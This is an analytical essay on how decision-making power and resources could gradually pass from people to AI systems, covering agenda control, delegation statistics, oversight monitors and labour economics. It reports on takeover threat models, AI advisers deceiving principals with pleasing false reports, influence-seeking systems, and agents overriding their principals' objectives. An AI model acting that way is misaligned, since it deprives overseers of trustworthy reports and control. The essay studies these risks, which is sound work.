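In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the group that makes the decisions. If two of them get votes alongside the five governors, a majority is four of the seven votes. Of the 35 possible groups of four, only five consist entirely of people. If the two AIs always vote together, they need two governors to win, and their opponents need four of the five to defeat them.

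With *agenda control*, people keep all their votes, but an AI chooses what they vote on. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism, because people never learn of the options that the AI left out. The order of the votes alone can also decide the result. Suppose five governors are choosing between a library, a sports hall and a garden. Two rank the library first, then the hall, then the garden. Two prefer the hall, then the garden, then the library, and one prefers the garden, then the library, then the hall. A majority prefers the library to the hall, the hall to the garden, and the garden to the library. If the governors vote first between the library and the hall, the library wins but then loses to the garden. Whoever sets the order can make any of the three win by choosing which pair is voted on first.

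Ali, Bernheim and colleagues found in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that an agenda setter with no vote can gain dictatorial power if it controls the agenda in real time and the voters' preferences are open to manipulation. They assume that everyone's preferences are common knowledge. A human chair rarely knows that much, but an AI that drafts all the governors' emails might come close. The setter's power depends on disagreement, since no order of votes would defeat a library that most governors ranked first.

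The main mathematical result in Moon and Boudreaux's report describes an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An organisation could measure how far it is from that state and whether it is approaching it faster. The coalition could consist of three human conspirators or three machines, so its membership matters as much as its size.

The report's key findings don't include a number for the tipping point. Moon and Boudreaux take the idea of a tipping point from earlier theories, in which people who make too few decisions eventually lack the skills, institutions and political standing to take decisions back. Boudreaux gives RAND three reasons why the end state might be permanent. The AIs in control would have to agree to return power, people might have forgotten how to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These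 are reasonable guesses about society, but they can't be established by counting coalitions.

He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each AI handles. Aghion and Tirole warned that the number of times a superior overrules a subordinate can mislead, because a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. An AI trained on approvals might learn the same caution, and people would then override it less often even though they had lost no control. The count can also fall because people have stopped reading the proposals.

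Moon and Boudreaux also recommend considering a minimum number of people in the coalitions that decide high-stakes matters. This would stop machines from outvoting all the humans, but a person whose vote is necessary may know as little as the publisher and approve whatever they are sent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a more relevant standard. It requires that people be able in practice to shape a system's important objectives, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements that govern it, but not that they supervise every action or understand every part of the system.

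### Getting what can be measured

In the publisher's case, a stays at 0.8 however capable the adviser becomes. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a reason to expect it to fall instead. Trial and error works very well for any goal that people can measure over a short time. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that succeed. But a campaign that wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no quick test of which conversations helped, so somebody has to understand the question.

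Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen this gap. It will be better at reducing reported crime than actual crime, and better at increasing someone's wealth on paper than her effective control over resources. People will choose targets that stand in for what they care about, and for a while they will notice when a target fails and fix it. Eventually, he thinks, the fixes will become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will leave them to systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something easy to measure.

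One of his examples is investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and want to use the profits to change the world. Their advisers end up manipulating them into believing they have succeeded, much like the woman who paid for wetlands and got data centres. None of the advisers needs a plan to take over. If investors keep the advisers whose reports please them, they will over time end up with advisers who are good at writing pleasing reports. The second half of the post adds systems that seek influence for its own sake, but the investors can lose their influence without such systems.

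Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that the principal's profit is verifiable, and this kind of failure removes that protection. Suppose the publisher believes a is 0.8 when it has fallen to 0.3. In the table's last column, she gets about 0.37 but thinks she is getting 0.81. If she knew the truth, a little more knowledge would be worth 0.70 to her instead of 0.21, and she would go back to reading manuscripts. Because the reports are false, she misses good books and sees no reason to check.

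The overselling that the Redwood Research essayist saw in Claude models is a milder version of this. Christiano's forecast holds only if such failures outgrow people's ability to correct them, which is its least supported step. Schools and police forces have long functioned despite bad measures, but the people who gamed those measures were usually no cleverer than the people who fixed them.

The forecast is also hard to test as events unfold. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and thinks they could reasonably disagree about whether AI systems' goals are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Some states might slow down anyway, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily.

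### Does economics support the worry?

Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists have studied unreliable agents for decades and their work doesn't suggest a catastrophe. An agent can earn extra pay, called an *agency rent*, when the principal and rival agents can't see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in proportion to the amount of activity. If AI lets people do twice as much, they would then lose about twice as much to unreliable agents and still gain overall.

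He found no result in this literature showing that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce only modest losses. He imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, hiring people to manage the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with cleverer managers. The publisher's figures support this view, since she ends up better off with an excellent adviser than with a mediocre one.

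But the same models usually assume that the principal is perfectly rational too. She can always refuse to delegate, so on average having the option never leaves her worse off. Christiano replied that when the agent is much cleverer than the principal, facts she could work out in theory are hidden from her in practice. Hanson answered that only some hidden facts, such as an agent's ability and effort, cause trouble, and that models with less rational principals had not shown huge losses either. Existing theory can't settle this, because few models include an agent who thinks of moves the principal has never imagined, and small changes in the assumptions often change the results.

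Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), discussed the example of the young monarch. Richard III was the protector of Edward V of England, but deposed him and then probably had him killed. Armstrong argued that economists study agents whom strong institutions can punish, but political agents have often betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on courts or rivals that can still restrain the agent.

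A reader objected that a list of deposed child rulers doesn't show whether a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely. That would require comparing how often advisers deposed children with how often they deposed adults. Another reader noted that Hanson was discussing the average agent, while the danger might come from a single powerful one. If each of 1,000 advisers independently had a 0.1% chance of a disastrous betrayal in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be 63%, even though nearly all of them would serve well.

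It isn't clear how far courts would restrain AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem of getting AI to do what people intend with the problem of gaps in contracts. A contract for peas, for example, may not specify what happens if the peas are rotten. A judge can fill that gap by asking what the parties would reasonably have expected, but no judge adds what an AI's developers forgot to reward in training. People might stop using systems that no court could control, which would protect them well against the failures they noticed.

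Comments under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* also mention an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), who gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Agents built on both models overrode their principal's objectives. This shows that conflict between principal and agent can arise when the agent is software, but those models are now old, and the experiment did not measure how large the losses would be in a company or a state.

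Even if Hanson is right about losses, influence could pass to machines. Suppose that each year AI advisers kept 1% of the wealth they managed and reinvested it at the same rate of return as their clients. After about 69 years the advisers would hold half of the total, though the clients might have become much richer every year. The AI systems would need a legal way to keep what they earned, and they would have to save all of it. Hanson accepts that useful AIs might come to control most capital, but treats this as a different and older concern. His argument is therefore much better evidence that people would stay well off than that they would keep control.

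### Second opinions

According to Hanson's summary of the literature, agents are also harder to manage when other agents can't see what they know and do, when they are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate. A publisher who distrusts her adviser could therefore hire a competing adviser, or pay an AI auditor to look for faults in her current adviser's proposals.

This helps more when the systems' errors are independent. If two advisers each make an unsuitable proposal 20% of the time, independent errors mean that both do so in only 4% of cases. With five advisers, all of them fail together about three times in 10,000. Suppose instead that a shared flaw misleads every adviser in 10% of cases, and independent errors raise each adviser's total error rate to 20%. Two advisers then fail together in about 11% of cases, and the publisher can't get that rate below 10% by adding more.

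There are several reasons to expect AI advisers to share flaws. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) expects a few companies and models to dominate at first, so that a few systems in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, so even competing advisers may share flaws. Competition can make the problem worse if advisers compete to please users. Claude's users tended to approve of the conversations that risked disempowering them, so an adviser that gave franker answers might lose customers to one that didn't.

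An auditor is also an agent, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden knowledge and conflicting goals cause trouble between AI systems as well as between AI and people. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system, and says they work only while the suppressor knows something the influence-seeker doesn't. If AI outthinks people, the auditors will have to be AI as well, and their makers will train them under similar pressures. An auditor that wins approval by reassuring the publisher has little incentive to warn her about problems.

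Auditors are most useful when they find something a person can check herself. Aghion and Tirole call information *hard* if the other party can verify it without effort once told. If an auditor reports that chapter six copies another book, the publisher can compare the two in ten minutes without trusting the auditor. When information is hard, even a principal who knows nothing can withhold approval until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful proposals. But if the adviser claims that a novel will still have readers in twenty years, and the auditor agrees, the publisher can check only that they agree.

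## How much deciding has been handed to AI so far

Most statistics about AI measure how much work it does, which is a poor guide to how much it decides. A secretary can type every letter an office sends without choosing what any of them says. Delegation can be divided into four stages, which a village shop might go through in using AI to order its bread. At first the AI *does the work*, filling in the order form after the shopkeeper decides on forty loaves. Then it *recommends* forty loaves and waits for her to agree. Later it *decides subject to veto*, sending the order at six o'clock unless she cancels it. Finally it *decides alone*, and she learns how many loaves it ordered only when they are delivered.

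These stages describe formal arrangements, and practice may differ. A shopkeeper who approves every AI recommendation without checking it still has the right to decide but has little real control over the decisions. How often people overrule AI therefore matters, as well as which stage they have reached.

### Inside AI companies

AI companies seem to have delegated more to AI than anyone else has, and nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. Anthropic's share had reached 80% by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Both figures measure how much code AI wrote, not who chose what the code should do or how carefully anyone read it. At Anthropic, human review of code is now the bottleneck.

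Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude directs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the resulting index, which is based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5.

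Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. There is also no standard method for comparing the result with other companies. The index counts work rather than decisions. A manager may take ten minutes to choose which experiment to run, and Claude may then do a month of work on it. AI could therefore lead most of the work while people still make every important choice.

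OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that something like this is happening at the company. By mid-August, its agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps themselves) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. The share of tasks in which people stepped in also doesn't separate cases where they rescued an agent from cases where they changed their minds about what it should do.

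OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In support, it reports that high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence, because an important decision can take very few words ("cancel it"). A better test would compare what the agents recommended with what managers then did.

Anthropic compared next steps proposed by its models with those human researchers had taken, and reported that the models' were better in 64% of 129 cases. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. The result therefore shows that models can sometimes give useful advice about what to do next, but not that they generally have better judgement than researchers.

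The clearest move from one stage to another has happened in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The agent used to ask users to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests and that such review can become habitual. Since August 2026, a classifier has reviewed the actions by default, except on the Enterprise plan, where customers still have to switch this on. The agent now decides subject to a veto, which another AI usually holds.

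An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people were careless, because they may have refused exactly the 3% of requests that were dangerous. Checking this requires giving people requests known to be dangerous, as in a test described by Hyrax, a site for software developers. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. A reviewer also has to approve safe commands, since blocking everything would catch every dangerous one, but the decline among the human testers still strongly suggests that they became less careful.

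People behaved differently when the agent showed them a whole plan. Hyrax reports that they rejected 39% of plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. Plans may also be worse than commands, or make users realise that they want something else. In either case, the users' wishes changed what happened. Experience also seems to change how people supervise. In a study that Resilient Cyber summarises, experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. They had stopped checking each step and were watching for problems instead.

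It is harder to watch many agents at once. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. According to Mint, an online monitor examined each action before it took effect and blocked one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. Since the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, people received one case for roughly every 4.5 million decisions. Staff also see the results of the agents they direct, which gives people another check. But if the monitors miss a kind of problem, people may have little chance of noticing it in the cases they aren't sent.

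### Firms and public bodies

Outside the AI industry, the main surveys mostly record whether firms use AI at all. The US Census Bureau put the share at 22% in July 2026, which includes any firm that uses AI, whether to draft an occasional email or to set every price. The consultancy McKinsey reported in August that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, 57% said they used agents for multi-step tasks. These last two figures come closer to measuring delegation, but they don't show what the agents may do without asking. They may also be too high, because managers have some reason to sound up to date and Anthropic sells AI to businesses.

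Logs of actual use avoid that problem. Claims Journal (2025) reports that 77% of businesses' use of Claude through its programming interface was automation, often with the whole task delegated. A high figure is unsurprising because businesses use this interface to build Claude into their own software, which can run without anyone at a keyboard. A delegated task, such as copying totals from invoices, may also involve very little choice.

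Use is more evenly split among people who chat with Claude. In early 2025, 57% of it was collaborative and 43% was automated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Automation then overtook collaboration, but by November Anthropic found that collaboration was ahead again. Software engineering accounted for close to half of AI agents' actions in Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, and most other industries had very small shares.

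The titles governments give AI systems don't always match the power those systems have. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public contracts. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella, so the title seems to have carried no legal power. In January 2026 Medicare, the American health programme, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. The software may speed up an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse.

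In the late 2010s, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme gave much more power to much simpler software. It used yearly tax figures to estimate people's fortnightly incomes and demanded that they repay benefits. Often no official had checked the debt, and people had to prove that the software was wrong. A royal commission later found the scheme unlawful. The software did simple arithmetic and few people would call it AI, which shows that a government can hand decisions to even very simple software.

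Courts usually use AI only for recommendations. Some American judges receive a score from the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a trial of the assessment in which judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and several other studies in which people often overrode such tools. Judges who overrule a tool keep real authority, and *Man and machine* reports that some judges do better than the tool. But they may also use that authority badly. In sentencing, a defendant's age, employment and race all helped to predict when judges would depart from the advice.

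### What people hand over in private

People use AI voluntarily when deciding whether to leave a partner or apologise to a sister. The best evidence on how much they do this comes from a study by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on separate scales for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

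The scale for actions matches the four stages most closely. A user who asks "should I send this now?" but keeps the final say scores mild. One who regularly asks what to do scores moderate, and one who hands over many decisions in several parts of life scores severe. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages in full, chose the emojis and told users to wait three or four hours before sending. Although Claude was formally only recommending, users often sent the messages unchanged and returned for the next instruction.

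Severe ratings were rare, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or society, were rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. People therefore seem to hand over their judgement most often on decisions that depend most on their own values.

The team also looked for signs that harm had followed. They found that in 0.018% of conversations, people had taken actions they came to regret or that otherwise went against their values, and in 0.048%, people had adopted distorted beliefs. They regard these figures as minimum estimates. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team doesn't know why, and a change in who leaves feedback could explain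 it.

The ratings are uncertain. Claude was judging its own conversations, and when the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would fail only when the human rating was "severe." I trust the large differences between topics more than the exact rates.

### How often people overrule advice

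Experiments can show how well people tell good AI advice from bad, because the experimenters know which advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was correct in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the correct advice, which is only slightly better than rejecting advice at random. They accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 63.9% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's advice.

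When the experimenters changed how they displayed the AI's advice, people's trust in the AI changed, but they did not get better at telling when to trust it. With one display, people accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77.4% of the correct advice but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice.

In other experiments, people often stuck to their own judgment after seeing an AI's advice. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) estimated how likely something was, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. After the AI had contradicted something they felt nearly sure of, they revised their next estimate in only 10.7% of cases, compared with 22% in all other cases. These results make it hard to believe that people simply defer to machines, and they suggest that a single apparent mistake can make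 people ignore good advice.

People may be easier to influence when they have no opinion yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave participants six questions that they could decline to answer, and let some of them consult an AI. Those with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. This matters for delegation because organisations often wait, or ask somebody else, when people say they don't know.

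These were mostly short, low-stakes tasks for strangers. An experienced doctor knows more than someone answering questions online, which helps her catch mistakes. But she may also see hundreds of recommendations a week, and the Claude Code test suggests that repetition makes people less careful.

### Does slow adoption keep people in charge?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to rearrange buildings, jobs and habits. Hospitals and courts will have to make similar changes for AI, and they will move more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, much as factory work came to mean running machines.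 They think people can do this without reading everything an AI produces, because they can also use monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

The evidence so far supports their argument about pace. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, 78% of American firms in the Census figures still weren't using AI, and agents were doing little outside software. The rise from under 1% to 26% at Anthropic took six months, but the company knows its own product better than any customer does, and much of its work is code, which it can test and undo. A hospital that wanted to let AI choose treatments would have neither advantage, so it probably won't move as quickly.

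Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they expect people to go on supervising AI. Slow adoption gives an organisation years to design good checks, but the people doing the checking may stop paying attention within an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Anthropic then replaced tired reviewers with a better safeguard, as they would expect a sensible company to do. I think this is right about dangerous commands. But a classifier that stops an agent from deleting a database doesn't assess whether the project is worth doing. To stay in charge, people have to keep making that judgement and know enough to make it well.

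Some researchers want to build in deliberate obstacles that keep people involved at steps chosen in advance. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face argues for this "strategic friction" in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Claude Code users who were asked to approve every command soon stopped paying attention, but they often rejected plans. Asking people to make a few real decisions, such as whether to accept a plan, may therefore preserve more human influence than asking for permission hundreds of times.

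### What researchers want to measure

RAND suggests watching how often people override AI, but this rate needs careful definition because people may follow advice they already agreed with. Suppose a judge follows a tool's advice in 70 cases out of 100. If she would have made the recommended decision in 60 cases anyway, the advice changed her mind in 10 of the 40 cases where they disagreed, or 25%. If she would have agreed in only 30, it changed her mind in 40 of 70, or 57%. Where the data allow, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation. Few workplaces record what someone would have done without the advice.

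Combining measures also helps. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI tools that help people look for a home, recommends recording how often users reject a suggestion and how often they open the explanation for it. If users accept nearly every suggestion and open almost no explanations, they are probably not checking the suggestions.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen measures for AI companies. They are interested in the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight the work needs and what it gets. Companies could, for example, survey staff each time they make a high-stakes decision and ask what part AI played. They could also keep a list of the actions that AI may take without approval. Both are fairly easy to start, although someone has to decide which decisions count as high-stakes. Tagging AI's work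 by how closely people checked it, then counting the faults that turned up later, would take more effort but come nearest to measuring the gap directly.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What anyone publishes |
|---|---|---|
| How often people overrule AI | Whether their approval means much, if the AI's errors are known | Anthropic for Claude Code, and researchers for experiments |
| Time people spend on review | Whether they could have understood what they approved | Apparently no regular figures |
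| Actions AI may take without approval | How much formal authority it has | Some product settings, but apparently no full list for any company |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether it influences the choices that matter most | OpenAI's general statement that people make them |
| Money AI spends without approval | How much it controls outright | Apparently no regular figures |
| Faults in AI's work, by level of checking | Whether the checking does any good | Apparently no regular figures |

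Chan and colleagues propose measuring spending by the share of a company's AI research budget that goes to computing. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing researchers or that chips have become more expensive, and in either case people may have approved every payment. A record of what AI systems buy without human approval would be more informative, and companies whose agents can make purchases presumably have the data.

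Outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy and voluntary. The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 leading agents and found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Published figures can also have faults that only an outsider notices. METR, which tests AI systems, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence about automated research (METR, 2026). It concluded that the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic now plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives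 over 25% of its research and development*).

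## Income and ownership: how resources could pass to machines

People influence events through their money as well as their decisions, and AI could reduce what they earn without taking anything they own. When a self-service till replaces a cashier, she loses her wage, but the savings go to other people, such as the shop's owner, the till's maker or customers who pay lower prices. Resources pass to machines only if machines come to own them or decide how people's property is used.

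### Why wages could rise and then fall

Technology can make labour more valuable and later make it nearly worthless. Carriages made horses more useful, and then cars replaced them. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used a standard growth model to show how machines could do the same to people. Total output, Y, is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and training. The exponents show how much each input matters, so 1% more labour raises output by α%. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is αY/L. While people do all the labour, better computers raise output per worker, and wages rise with it.

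Hanson then supposes that machines can also supply labour. Nobody builds machine workers until they can earn as much as other computers. The yearly cost of using a computer is (I − p)P, where P is its price, I is the interest rate and p is the rate at which the price changes. Since p is negative when computers are getting cheaper, the owner has to cover the interest and also the value that the computer loses. Once machine workers exist, people have to compete with them, so

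wage = (I − p)P.

If the interest rate is steady, wages now fall as fast as computer prices. With prices halving every two years, a salary of $40,000 drops to $20,000 after two years and $1,250 after ten.

Meanwhile the economy speeds up. Before machine workers arrive, it grows at the rate

g = (a + αh − γp) / (1 − β − γ),

where a and h are the growth rates of technology and the human population. Hanson's cautious estimates (α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1%, h = 1.5%) give growth of 4.3% a year. Afterwards computers do the work of labour too, so α drops out of the population term and joins γ in the other two places. Growth jumps to 45%, because investors can now expand the workforce as fast as they can pay for it.

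People who keep a fixed share of capital would therefore get much richer. Suppose that when machine workers arrive, a woman earns $40,000 in wages and $2,000 from shares, and her share income grows with the economy. Her income falls to about $22,000 after three years but passes its original $42,000 within seven. In the seventh year, a neighbour who started on the same wage but owns no shares earns about $3,500.

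In a more gradual version of the model, machines take over one kind of job at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Each job that machines do well makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. Wages might also keep rising if people insisted on human waiters or nurses. If such work kept labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, wages would grow with the economy, which would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

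The model leaves out wear and tear and assumes investors can build machines instantly, so I wouldn't rely on the 45% figure. The fall in wages requires only that machines can do the same work as people and keep getting cheaper.

### When labour's share goes to zero

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compared many models to see when AI would drive it to zero. The answer depends mainly on how easily capital can replace labour. They write output as

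Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where A and B now measure the productivity of capital and labour, and a higher ρ means that capital can replace labour more easily. The labour share is then (BL/Y)^ρ. To see what ρ does, suppose that capital and labour start out equally plentiful, and then capital increases a hundredfold.

| How well capital replaces labour | ρ | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
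| Poorly | −1 | Rises from 50% to 99% | Almost 4 times as high |
| Well, but not perfectly | 0.5 | Falls from 50% to 9% | 5.5 times as high |
| Perfectly | 1 | Falls from 50% to 1% | Unchanged |

The middle row shows that wages can rise greatly while the labour share approaches zero. Wages themselves fall towards zero only if machines replace people perfectly and something else, such as land, is scarce. Machine labour then becomes so plentiful that an extra worker, human or machine, adds almost nothing to output, and in some of these models landowners receive nearly all the income.

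Labour can also keep a positive share of income if some necessary work still needs people. In one model, robots can do everything except build more robots, so human labour limits the number of robots. In another, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain. If people save enough, labour keeps part of the income and wages continue to grow.

Trammell and Korinek connect this to the control of resources. They find models reassuring when human work remains a bottleneck, and more worrying when capital can grow, do research and improve itself without human help. A bottleneck gives bargaining power to the people who do that work, but they may be few. If machines needed only a few thousand people to repair chip factories, those people would be powerful and everyone else would gain little.

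### What has happened to pay so far

For most of the last century, American workers received roughly 60% of national income, and economists came to treat the share as nearly constant. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the official series for businesses outside farming fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

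Another measure is the share of the economy's total income that goes to employees' pay and benefits. It peaked at about 58% in 1970 and fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income, compared with an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

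AI can't have caused most of the decline in US workers' share of GDP, which began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s. Economists attribute it to older technology, cheap imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI might explain part of the recent drop, but McGeever writes in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?* that it is unclear how many layoffs at Amazon and other large firms are related to AI. He expects companies and shareholders to receive most of the gains from any AI boom.

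An AI boom can also lower the labour share before AI replaces any workers. Taiwan makes much of the world's AI hardware, and employee pay fell to a record low of 41.27% of its GDP in 2025, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高*). A government statistician said the share falls as electronics factories grow because they need a lot of equipment and relatively few workers. He added that some of the profits reach households as dividends.

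The clearest sign that AI is replacing workers would appear among people starting their careers, who do more of the routine work that AI does well. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to those in the least exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the most exposed jobs did not show the same fall.

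Sceptics point out that interest rates rose in 2022 and that technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. The study compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hit the whole firm equally. It can't rule out that firms short of money cut junior programmers before junior salespeople for reasons unrelated to AI.

The 2026 figures for wages are just as hard to interpret. Average pay in America rose 3% in the year to November, less than prices, even though unemployment was only 4%. In Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*, the Bloomberg economist Anna Wong speculates that companies' use of AI is holding wages down, because pay rises in services have diverged from those in goods industries. Those industries also differ in other ways, so the divergence is a reason to investigate further but doesn't show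 that AI is the cause.

Even if AI caused all of these changes, the income would have gone to people. Many workers have gained from rising share prices through their retirement accounts. A falling labour share mostly moves influence from workers to owners. Because ownership is spread less equally than work, this concentrates influence.

### How ownership could move

An AI could gain control of resources while humans still legally own them. Suppose an AI runs a company with $100 million of profit, pays $10 million to shareholders and reinvests the rest in projects it has chosen. The shareholders own all the projects, but the AI directs 90% of the profit. As with the pension fund, the shareholders keep their influence only if the projects would have been different had they wanted something else.

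Fees could transfer ownership itself to AI systems, as with the AI advisers that kept and reinvested 1% a year. A human fund manager spends much of their fees on things like houses and schooling, so the money returns to other people.

Errors can have the same effect as fees if one side is better at finding them. Suppose a manager makes 100 mistakes of $100 each, half in its favour and half in its clients'. It finds and corrects all 50 that cost it money, while the clients notice and have corrected only 10 of the 50 that cost them money. The clients lose $4,000, though the manager never intended to cheat them and every correction it made was fair.

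Finally, someone could take the property. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, although nobody disputed who owned them. Owners' control of their property depends on the people or systems that enforce their rights, and those enforcers might one day be machines.

The law now blocks some of these routes. No major legal system lets an AI own property in its own name, so any fee an AI earns goes to whoever owns the AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every company director must be a human being.

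Acting on an owner's behalf is much easier for an AI. Under the model law on electronic transactions that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract even if no person has read its terms. Wyoming has allowed algorithms to manage certain limited liability companies since 2021. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up such a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then resign as its last member. The program would then in effect own the company. But many states dissolve a company that has no members, and courts might refuse to recognize the arrangement.

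Software can also control money without owning it. Spending from a cryptocurrency wallet requires only its secret key, which a program can store and use. A court could rule that the money belongs to a person, but the ruling would do little if nobody could find the key or stop the program.

### Does early wealth last?

Christiano argued in 2014 that machine intelligence could make the distribution of wealth unusually durable. Large fortunes tend to lose their influence over time, and he thought this was mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody can own them. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income, since most income goes to workers. Governments also tax the fortune, and when its owner dies, it passes to heirs and managers who want other things.

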